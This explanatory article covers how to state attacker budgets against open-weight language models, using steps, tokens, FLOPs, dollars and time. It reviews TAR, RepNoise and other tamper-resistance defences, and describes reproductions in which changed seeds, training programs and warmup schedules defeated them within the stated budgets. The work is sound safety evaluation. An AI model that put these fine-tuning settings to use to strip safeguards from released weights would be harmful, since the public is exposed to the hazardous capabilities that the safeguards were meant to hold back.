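# Units for stating attacker budgets against open-weight models: steps, tokens, FLOPs, dollars and time

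## What is an attacker budget, and why does a claim of tamper resistance need one?

An attacker budget is the amount of some resource that someone making a security claim assumes an attacker will use. In work on open-weight language models, the resource is usually training. If a developer states that a safeguard survives a thousand updates to the model's weights, or ten thousand training examples, that figure is the budget. Developers use several units, and converting between them requires further facts about the attack.

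An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, several billion of them even in a small language model, and they determine what text the model produces. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter what goes in and comes out, check who holds an account and have staff watch for misuse. Once the weights are public, those protections no longer apply, because whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

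That leaves safeguards in the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to train hazardous knowledge out of it, which researchers call unlearning. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activations while it runs, to defeat such a safeguard. An attacker can tamper by pruning, which deletes selected weights, but researchers most often study fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data.

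A few steps of fine-tuning remove ordinary refusal training, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder than usual. Only the second condition is realistic, and it is a matter of degree, so anyone claiming durability needs to state how much harder removal is.

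### The attacker moves second

The developer publishes a fixed set of weights, often with a paper that explains the defence, and cannot change the copies that people have downloaded. An attacker can then use the weights and any such paper to make as many attempts as patience and money allow. A failed attempt takes computing time and some effort, but the attacker can start again from the original download.

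Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic, and OpenAI restored the old version. It did not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Attackers choose how long to train. A developer who tests a safeguard against 1,000 steps of training learns only how well it resists attackers who stop there. A real attacker who sees no progress by then can continue to 10,000 steps, or change the settings and start again.

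### One step of fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the texts in a training set more probable. In an attack, the training set usually contains examples of what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

A step begins when the training program draws a batch, a handful of sequences from the training set. The batch size is the number of sequences in it. The model assigns a probability p to each token in the batch, given the tokens before it, and the program computes the loss, which is the average of −log(p) over those tokens. The value of −log(p) is about 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01, so the loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens in the text.

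The program then works backwards through the model to find the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Finally the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates every trainable weight at once. In the simplest version

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

and the learning rate is thus the factor that scales how far a step moves the weights. Most fine-tuning of language models uses a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square and divides the first by the root of the second. The size of the move then depends mainly on the learning rate and rather little on the raw size of the gradient. After the update the step is over, and the next batch comes in.

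A few more settings complete the description of a run. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 10,000 examples and a batch size of 8, an epoch takes 1,250 steps. Sequence length is the number of tokens in one training sequence. The learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes over the run. The rate may stay constant, climb from near zero over the first steps (warm-up), or fall along a curve towards the end (usually cosine decay).

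In full fine-tuning, the optimizer may change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products it adds to those weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA for that matrix trains one 4,096 by 16 matrix and one 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together have about 131,000. This saves a lot of memory, so people with modest hardware use it. An update to the small matrices still counts as a step.

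Qi and colleagues ran six fine-tuning configurations against one safeguard. All six used AdamW, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps. They differed in batch size (32 or 64), schedule, data, and whether the optimizer trained all the weights or only a small part of them.

### A claim without an amount

Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data, and that a developer can hope only to make the work onerous. An attacker with the data and computing power to train a comparable model from scratch can produce one with no safeguards. Having the open weights as well cannot make that attacker worse off, so the budget needed to defeat any safeguard is at most the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

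Calling a model tamper-resistant doesn't help anyone choose between two safeguards unless the developer also says how much tampering the safeguard survives. The claim is false of every model if it means that the safeguard survives unlimited tampering, and true of nearly every model if it means that the safeguard survives some, because even plain refusal training survives a small enough update.

Stating a budget makes a claim of tamper resistance testable. If B* is the smallest budget with which some attack succeeds, a developer who claims that a safeguard survives tampering up to a budget B is claiming that B* is greater than B. One successful attack with budget C shows that B* is at most C. Failed attacks show much less, because the claim covers every attack that fits the budget, including those nobody thought to try. Qi and colleagues therefore hold that a developer with a general claim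 must test against the whole space of weight changes, or else describe a narrower threat model (who attacks, and by what means) and test thoroughly within it.

Two safeguards published in 2024 come with stated attacker budgets. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 simulated adversaries, most of which used fine-tuning with different settings. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model protected by Representation Noising (RepNoise) still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Both teams left pruning and other methods out of scope. Because one budget is in steps and the other is in examples, the two figures don't show which safeguard withstood more.

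### What goes into a safe's rating

Qi and colleagues borrow an example from makers of safes, who have faced this problem for much longer. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert who attacks it with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the amount of time.

UL 687, the American standard behind the rating, narrows the claim further by specifying which parts of the safe are attacked and what counts as success. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), TL-15 covers attacks on the door and front face only, while a separate class, TL-15X6, covers attacks on the whole body. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a dealer's summary, describes a "limited degree of protection" against common mechanical and electrical hand tools, and defines entry as opening the door or making a hole of six square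 inches through the door or front.

According to *Burglary Ratings*, by another dealer, Safe and Vault Store, the 15 minutes are also net working time, so the clock stops when the tool comes off the safe. The testers know the design from its blueprints and can plan between bouts without using up the allowance. The dealer says that its own safecrackers, working legally and with the right tools, often need between one and eight hours, and that buyers often mistake the rating for the time a break-in needs. In fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to net working time is the length of the one run that worked, excluding data preparation and failed runs.

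Time alone would not be enough to rank safes. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) defines the threat within a given period by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a related scheme for gun safes, in which the tests for the top two levels both last ten minutes. The top level is harder because the testers use better tools and a hole of two square inches is enough to fail the safe, while the level below allows up to six.

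One way to deal with this is to state a separate budget for each kind of attack. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, as it stood in 2002, set such budgets for safes that hold tightly controlled drugs: 10 man-minutes against forced entry, 30 man-minutes against surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours against manipulation of the lock. (Two people use up 10 man-minutes in five minutes.) A developer could likewise state separate amounts for full fine-tuning, LoRA and pruning.

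The other way is to build a compound unit. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 version of the European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, which measures resistance to attack in resistance units. One unit corresponds to a minute's use of a tool with coefficient 1 and basic value 0. The coefficient, in units per minute, is higher for tools whose noise or smoke would attract attention. The basic value is a fixed number of units added for the difficulty of obtaining and carrying the tool and for the knowledge needed to use it well. Four minutes with a hypothetical tool of coefficient 5 and basic value 10 would come to 4 × 5 + 10 = 30 units, the minimum for the lowest grade of safe. Testers must also choose the tools and plan of attack that they think are most likely to give the lowest score, which is roughly what one would want from a developer testing its own safeguard.

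A safe delays a thief, which gives someone a chance to catch them. Under Safe and Vault Store's guidelines, a TL-15 safe suits contents worth up to $100,000, or up to $200,000 if the building has a burglar alarm. Tamper resistance differs from a safe because nobody can fit an alarm to downloaded weights. The attacker works unobserved, so a delay matters only through what it costs the attacker. After one success, the attacker can also give the altered model to everyone else for free.

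### The units, and what they are units of

A step is one update of the weights by the optimizer, computed from one batch. A training example is one item in the training set, such as a question with its answer. Tokens processed are all the tokens the model trains on, including repeats, whereas unique tokens count each text once. FLOPs are the total number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, in a computation (the same letters sometimes stand for a chip's rate of operations per second). Time may mean clock hours or GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. Dollars are the price of the computing and, in a thorough count, of data and labour too. Skill has no natural unit, though security evaluators have devised scales for it.

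These units do not all measure the same kind of thing. People who discuss tamper resistance tend to conflate what the attacker spends, what the training run does to the model, and whether the attack succeeds.

The same 1,000-step run can cost one attacker more than another. An attacker who rents processors pays by the hour, while a student with the use of an idle university cluster pays nothing. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal changes to the model either. If two attackers spend $500 each, one of them may pick a learning rate so low that the weights hardly move.

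Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the chosen test and threshold. Rosati and colleagues scored how harmful the model's answers were. Tamirisa and colleagues measured accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and aimed to keep it near the level of random guessing. After an attack, a model might comply with harmful requests but lack the knowledge to score above chance on WMDP, so the attack would succeed only by the first measure.

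Steps, tokens and FLOPs describe the training run, while dollars measure what the attacker spends on it, as do GPU-hours for anyone who pays for them. A developer who claims resistance up to 5,000 steps is reporting the length of the run and the outcome of some test, but not how much the attacker had to spend.

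## Why does a number of fine-tuning steps not say how much training was done?

A step count does not show how much training was done unless one also knows how much text went into each update and how far each update moved the weights, both of which the attacker chooses. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with limited computing power and gives 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of the limit. But the paper's test attacks differ in batch size, learning rate, schedule and optimizer, so 500 steps can involve very different amounts of computation.

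### Text per step

If every sequence in every batch is full, then

tokens processed = steps × batch size × sequence length

Papers could report two runs as 1,000-step attacks even if one trained on 512 times as many tokens as the other. With one sequence of 512 tokens in each batch, the model trains on 512,000 tokens in 1,000 steps, about as much text as four novels. With 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch, it trains on about 262 million tokens in the same number of steps.

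The formula gives an upper limit, because most sequences aren't full. Sequences in a batch usually have to be the same length, so training programs fill out the shorter ones with blank tokens, called padding. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran attacks of 3,375 steps with a batch size of 8 and sequences of at most 512 tokens. Each attack therefore used 27,000 examples, counting repeats, and at most 13.8 million tokens. The shorter the examples, the lower the actual number of tokens.

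Some programs avoid the waste by packing, which joins several short examples into one sequence. Thirteen examples of 150 tokens fit into a sequence of 2,048 tokens, so a packed batch of 8 sequences holds 104 examples instead of 8.

Loss masking also changes how much training a step contains. It leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Zloczower and colleagues mask the prompt and the padding, so that only the tokens of the harmful answer produce the gradient, and they plot the attacker's budget in those tokens. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models for ordinary business tasks on 5,000 examples from each of four datasets. At a batch size of 8, one pass through any of the datasets takes 625 steps, but the number of tokens per example that counted towards the loss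 differed between datasets by a factor of 18 to 23.

Even the batch size can be ambiguous. When a chip has too little memory to process a large batch at once, the program splits the batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end, which is called gradient accumulation. Zloczower and colleagues used two pieces of four examples for each update. A log that counted pieces would show 6,750 "steps" for the same run, twice the number of updates. With several chips, "batch size 8" may mean eight sequences per chip per piece. On four chips with four pieces per update, that makes 128 sequences per step. The most useful figure is the effective batch size, which counts all the sequences that contribute to one update.

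### Movement per step

AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so over a whole run no weight can move much further than the sum of the learning rates. For 1,000 steps at a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ that sum is 0.01, and at 10⁻⁴ it is 0.1. Weights actually move less than this because successive steps partly cancel, but the limit is still ten times higher at the second rate for the same number of steps and the same text. Zloczower and colleagues ran every attack at both of these peak rates and at one in between.

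The effect of a given learning rate also depends on the fine-tuning method and the optimizer. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the best rate for LoRA was about 10⁻³, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent multiplies the learning rate by the raw gradient, so a rate that suits AdamW may barely change the weights. Muon, a newer optimizer, did best at about a third of AdamW's rate.

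The learning-rate schedule also affects how much training a given number of steps does. With a linear warmup from zero and cosine decay back to zero, the rate averages half its peak in both phases, so its sum over the run is about half that of a constant rate at the peak. O'Neill and colleagues compared constant rates with cosine decay on one 8-billion-parameter model, using LoRA and the same examples for both schedules. At 10⁻⁴, which is too low for LoRA, the constant rate gave a lower loss in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 0.0175 nats (the unit of −log(p) when the logarithm is natural). At 10⁻³, cosine decay was better in all six, by 0.0448 nats. At 3 × 10⁻³, the constant runs became unstable and finished with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their own best checkpoints. These results fit a simple explanation in which extra movement helps when the rate is too low, and smaller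 moves at the end help when the rate is well chosen.

### Step 100 of a long run

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints between step 1 and step 3,375 of one long attack. They warn against treating each checkpoint as the result of a shorter attack, although doing so takes less compute than running the shorter attacks separately. Their learning rate starts at zero and warms up over 337 steps. The first step therefore processes a batch and raises the step counter to 1, but leaves the released model's weights unchanged.

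By step 100, the learning rate has reached only 29% of its peak, and the training so far is equivalent to about 15 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who had planned for 100 steps would have fit the whole schedule into them. With the same proportions, a tenth for warmup and the rest for decay, that training would be equivalent to about 50 steps at the peak rate, and the model would also settle as the rate fell at the end.

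Later checkpoints of a long run also differ from short attacks, but it is harder to guess in which direction. By step 1,000, the long run has done the equivalent of about 800 steps at the peak learning rate, compared with 500 for an attack planned to end there. But its learning rate is still at 89% of the peak, and O'Neill and colleagues' comparison suggests that a model at that point could gain from lowering the rate. A safeguard that looks intact at step 100 of a long run has not been tested against a 100-step attack.

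### Fewer steps, more examples

Even if an attacker does everything else well, the number of steps needed to reach a given result depends on the batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out this relationship for neural networks in general in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*.

Each step follows an estimate of the gradient of the loss over all the training data, and the variance of an estimate from a batch of B examples is proportional to 1/B. When the batch is very small, each step is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes the step almost twice as useful. This benefit shrinks as the batch grows, and once the estimate is close to exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation for almost no gain.

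To put numbers on this, McCandlish and colleagues approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic function. If the learning rate is the best one for the batch size, the expected fall in loss from one step is

fall = largest possible fall / (1 + B_noise/B)

where B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradient differs between examples compared with its size. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components divided by the squared length of the gradient. A batch of exactly B_noise examples achieves half the largest possible fall.

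Over a full run, the number of steps S needed for a given result then becomes

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

Here S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and B_crit, the critical batch size, is an average of the noise scale over the run. The number of examples processed, E, is S × B. Its minimum is E_min = S_min × B_crit, which the attacker approaches with very small batches, and multiplying out gives E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit). The two terms B_crit/B and B/B_crit have a product of 1, so

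(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

An attacker can save steps by processing more examples, or save examples by taking more steps. Suppose that S_min is 100 and B_crit is 64. All four attacks below then reach the same result, with 512 tokens per example:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 3.3 million |
| 8 | 900 | 7,200 | 3.7 million |
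| 64 | 200 | 12,800 | 6.6 million |
| 512 | about 113 | 57,600 | 29.5 million |

A developer who tested this safeguard for 800 steps at batch size 8 could truthfully report that it survived, but an attacker using batches of 64 would defeat it in 200 steps. Step counts also misrank the four attacks by how much training they involve, since the attack with the fewest steps processes almost nine times as much text as the one with the most.

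McCandlish and colleagues found that runs with batch sizes far below the critical one make similar progress per example processed, while runs with batch sizes far above it make similar progress per step. Steps would therefore be a good unit for attacks with very large batches. Little is known about the critical batch size in fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether real attacks use batches that large.

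### The learning rate has to follow

The formula assumes that the attacker finds the best learning rate at each batch size. For plain gradient descent, the best rate follows the same curve as the progress per step. In the example, where the noise scale is also 64, the best rate is one ninth of its maximum at batch size 8 and eight ninths at 512. If the attacker goes from 8 to 512 without changing the rate, the quadratic approximation gives about 480 steps instead of 113. Going from 512 to 8 without changing it makes the rate eight times too high, and any rate above twice the best one can make the loss rise.

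McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, first grows as a power of the batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task, and then levels off. So an experiment that increases only the batch size mixes the effect of a more accurate gradient with the effect of a less suitable learning rate.

The theory also assumes that each batch is a small sample of the dataset, which isn't true of every published attack. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes an attack on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat that used ten harmful examples for five epochs with a batch size of 10. Each batch was the whole dataset, so there was no sampling noise for a larger batch to remove. The attack took five steps and raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%. At batch size 1, the same five epochs would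 have taken 50 steps.

### How well the trade-off holds up

McCandlish and colleagues tested their formula on eight kinds of task, from recognising digits to playing the computer game Dota 2, and it fitted most runs closely. The critical batch sizes they measured ranged from about 20 to more than 10 million and typically grew at least tenfold during a run. None of the tasks involved fine-tuning a language model that had already been trained.

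Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the noise scale approximates the critical batch size only under assumptions that language-model training violates, such as the use of plain gradient descent. They measured the critical batch size directly during the initial training of OLMo, an open family of language models. From a saved checkpoint, they continued training at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens and took the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. For both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The concept of a critical batch size still holds, but the noise scale, which takes less compute to measure, does not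 look like a reliable way to estimate it.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again. As the critical batch size grew, they doubled the batch size twice, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of 2 each time. The model reached a slightly better loss than in the original run, with 43% fewer steps. Judged by steps alone, the better model would seem to have received little more than half as much training.

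For fine-tuning, the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues comes closest to a test. They trained nine models for one epoch on 5,000 examples, at batch sizes from 8 (625 steps) to 64 (about 78 steps), and tried a range of learning rates at each size. Smaller batches reached lower loss from the same text, as the formula predicts, but the best LoRA learning rate hardly changed. It rose by a factor of about 1.2 per doubling of the batch in the smaller Qwen models and not at all in the Llama models, whereas square-root scaling would give 1.4.

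Perhaps batches of 8 to 64 are already near or above the critical size for tasks like these. In the 2018 experiments, Adam's best learning rate stopped rising with batch size somewhat below the noise scale. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also suggests this. When a 1-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA and a tuned learning rate, its best accuracy was about 20% at batch sizes up to 128 and fell from 256 upwards. If that is right, steps are a better unit for fine-tuning than the worked example implies.

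This is thin evidence, though. O'Neill and colleagues fixed the number of examples and measured the loss, while a proper test would fix the loss and count the steps and examples that each batch size needs to reach it. The effect they found was also small. Although the number of steps varied eightfold for the same amount of text, batch size accounted for at most 7% of the variation in final loss between runs, while the choice of dataset accounted for 56 to 87%.

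### What happens to safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal as a side effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* describes training Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers. With the recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Further runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, and the paper suggests this is because they make updates larger and less stable. But an epoch at batch size 16 also has eight times as many steps as one at 128, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra steps from that of larger, less stable updates.

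Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate up to a plateau. The effect of batch size varied between settings. In one setting, with 100 training examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, while in another, with 2,000 examples, it increased as batch size decreased. The peak is roughly what one would expect if the learning rate suits some batch sizes better than others.

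Well-chosen settings can also make fine-tuning safer when the person doing it means no harm. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that a good choice of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. An attacker will choose settings that do the opposite. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two defences that rely on added safety data kept harmful output low only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful output rose rapidly outside that range. Those defences protect fine-tuning that the provider controls, so they are no use against someone who has downloaded the weights, but the findings show that we can infer little about one learning rate from a result at another.

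More fine-tuning steps don't reliably make a model more harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) contrasts an earlier study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs with another in which it generally rose. It adds that researchers usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings, and have done little to test different learning rates and optimizers.

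### The case for steps

Steps remain popular because every training program counts them, and the count requires no decision about padding, repeats or masked tokens. They also suit defences such as TAR, whose training includes simulated attacks of a set number of steps. Steps are therefore a natural unit for measuring how far the protection extends beyond those simulated attacks.

Steps also affect how long training takes. Each step has to wait for the one before, so an attacker needs at least S_min sequential steps, however many chips they have. McCandlish and colleagues therefore treat steps as the main determinant of training time and examples as the main determinant of the amount of computation. That holds for someone who can add chips as the batch grows. O'Neill and colleagues found that the time for one epoch hardly changed with batch size, although the number of steps changed eightfold.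 An attacker with a fixed set of chips is in much the same position, so their training time depends on the amount of text.

Steps are most useful for comparing two models under an identical attack. Zloczower and colleagues fine-tune each defended model and its undefended original with the same data, batch size, learning rate and schedule. Suppose that, in such a test at a constant learning rate, the attack succeeded on the original after 50 steps and on the defended model after 500. The defence would have multiplied the attacker's training by ten, and the ratio would be practically the same in tokens, because a step uses the same amount of text in both runs.

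That ratio applies to one set of settings, and papers seldom use the same settings. For example, studies of LoRA's many variants report conflicting gains, often on the same benchmarks, and *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) attributes the conflict to inconsistent batch sizes.

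## What happened when published step budgets were tested with other settings or longer runs?

Outside researchers repeated the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise but changed the order of the training data, the training program or the learning-rate schedule. Some runs defeated both safeguards within the budgets their developers had stated. In a later study, another group kept the settings fixed and ran the attacks for longer, and most of the six defences it tested also did badly.

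### How TAR came to claim thousands of steps

In the first of TAR's two stages, Tamirisa and colleagues train the model so that its internal representation of each token in hazardous text points towards a random vector. This brings accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to an average of 61.6%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

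The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. The training program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps and checks the attacked model's predictions on other hazardous text. It then restores the weights from before the attack and changes them so that the same attack would leave the predictions closer to uniform over all possible next tokens. For the biosecurity safeguard, the program does this 750 times, for a total of 48,000 simulated attack steps.

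When an attacker fine-tunes a model trained with TAR, the loss should not fall. In one test it stayed above 7 nats for all 1,000 steps, meaning the model gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. The same attack on LLMU, another unlearning method, needed fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to the range where hazardous knowledge usually returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried training with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the longer ones kept the attacker's loss high for longer. The number of steps that TAR withstands therefore depends partly on how long an attack its developers can simulate.

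TAR's resistance also depends on which attacks the team simulates in training. One test attack fine-tunes the model on hazardous text and then on ordinary text. It brought accuracy back to 58.7% when TAR's training left out two-phase attacks, but accuracy stayed at 29.7% when training included them. The team takes this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. That is fair, but they have to do so before release, and an attack nobody simulated may still succeed.

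Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance up to 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper, from 2024. They tested the biosecurity safeguard with 28 attacks, which lasted 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases, and accuracy afterwards averaged 31.3%. A later version lists the settings of 26 such attacks, which are mostly variations on one recipe. All but two use a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵, 22 have a batch size of 64 (the rest have 32 or 128), and 20 use AdamW. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the original 28 attacks fine-tuned on the same dataset, so the attacks are less varied than a reader might assume from their number.

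Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and TAR did not withstand them. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also report an average in which those two attacks have little weight. If, for example, the two LoRA attacks restored accuracy to the full 70% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the average would be 31%. That would look like a successful defence, even though any attacker who used LoRA could restore full accuracy. Qi and colleagues object to the average for this reason and want developers to emphasise the worst case.

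### The same attack, run five times

A random seed is the number a program uses to make its random choices, including the order in which it draws training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same settings and draw from the same examples in a different order.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published attacks on TAR, each 1,000 steps long, using the developers' code and public model with five seeds per attack. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The results varied widely, and the published figures fell within their range.

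If an attack works one time in five, a developer who runs it only once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and can easily miss the weakness in the safeguard. An attacker can try again, though how repeated attempts should count toward the attacker's budget is a separate question.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy in TAR's results partly to a component of the training library that had replaced their chosen seeds with a default. As a result, their test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, after which the runs diverged.

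They then tested TAR again with attacks of 500 steps, running each attack with three seeds and averaging the results. The two versions of the paper compare as follows:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Example of the attacker's limit | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Test attacks (biosecurity) | 28 | 26 |
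| Length of the test attacks | 1,000 steps by default, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Accuracy before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The ICLR 2025 abstract also uses "hundreds". Tamirisa and colleagues explain the new results in an appendix but don't comment on the change in wording. The 500-step finding is the obvious reason for that change.

The average after attack rose although the attacks were shorter, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the team had also retrained the model. They had removed biology text that was mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. An attacker could recover some of the knowledge from the first public model without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and read the answers from the full text of the replies, accuracy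 rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The retrained model no longer had this weakness.

Even the smaller claim needs some caution. An average over three seeds can hide a failure, since results of 25%, 25% and 65% average 38%. None of the attacks in the later list combines a long warmup with a falling learning rate, the most reliable kind of schedule in the tests by Qi and colleagues. They used it for 1,000 steps, so it is unclear whether TAR would survive 500 steps of it.

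Casper and colleagues draw the same contrast more generally, between the thousands of steps that developers have claimed and the several hundred that outside testers have confirmed. Those counts come from different attacks, so we can't infer the size of the gap in training from the gap in steps.

### RepNoise

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Rosati and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 and with 10,000 harmful examples at a batch size of 4, so the larger attack took 2,500 steps. Their program didn't shuffle the data and always chose the most probable next token when generating test answers, so repeating the test gave the same result.

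Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran the attacks five times at each of three learning rates. At the two higher rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published results again fell within the range of the new ones. With shuffling off, Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures. Rosati and colleagues had already warned that high learning rates could break the defence, but their own main results included these rates.

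Qi and colleagues picked TAR and RepNoise because both teams had clearly defined their attacker and stated what would count as failure. Both teams had also published their models and code, which made the tests possible.

### Another trainer, another schedule

Qi and colleagues then kept the models, data and settings but replaced each team's training program with a widely used open-source one. The attacks became more consistent and more successful, and RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model.

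Part of the difference lay in loss masking. The original RepNoise attack computed the loss on every token, including the prompt and the padding, so some of its training went into predicting blanks. The replacement computed it on the answers only. Both programs would have logged the same number of steps. (The original test had another flaw, which the new runs kept for the sake of comparison: about three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data for training and attacking the defence.)

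The learning-rate schedule strongly affected how well TAR resisted attack. At the start of an ordinary attack on a TAR model, the gradients are very large and the loss spikes. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR appears resistant because the first few updates then push the weights so far off that the model never recovers. They tested this with a longer warmup, which keeps the early updates small, followed by a decaying learning rate. The spike largely disappeared, and the attack restored most of the model's accuracy every time, with the same number of steps, batch size and peak learning rate.

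This result counts against ranking attacks by the size of the training run. The most successful attack used the same amount of text as the attacks that often failed, and the sum of its learning rates was only about half theirs.

The new schedule also worked when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on biology text that the developers had wanted it to remember, which shouldn't teach a model hazardous facts that it has truly lost. Most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights, and the attack made it accessible again. This changes what a developer's budget should measure, because an attacker doesn't need to find hazardous text and train on it to recover hidden knowledge. That work would set a minimum budget only if the knowledge were gone.

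### Running for longer

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They used a standard check from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), which is to double the number of attack iterations and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first test was too short.

They also argue that defences may fail against longer attacks, because all fifteen they reviewed are designed around a limited attacker. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change a little. Others simulate a short attack, sometimes of a single step. Nothing in these designs maintains the protection against larger changes or longer attacks. This explains why no guarantee exists for longer attacks, but it doesn't predict when a defence will fail. TAR's developers trained it against 64-step attacks, and its loss plateau lasted about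 500 steps, so protection can extend well beyond the attack used in training.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Vaccine, VAA and a method adapted from unlearning are meant to keep safe behaviour stable under small changes. Booster penalises the progress that a simulated harmful step makes. CTRAP and SDD are meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, which would leave the attacker with a harmful but useless model.

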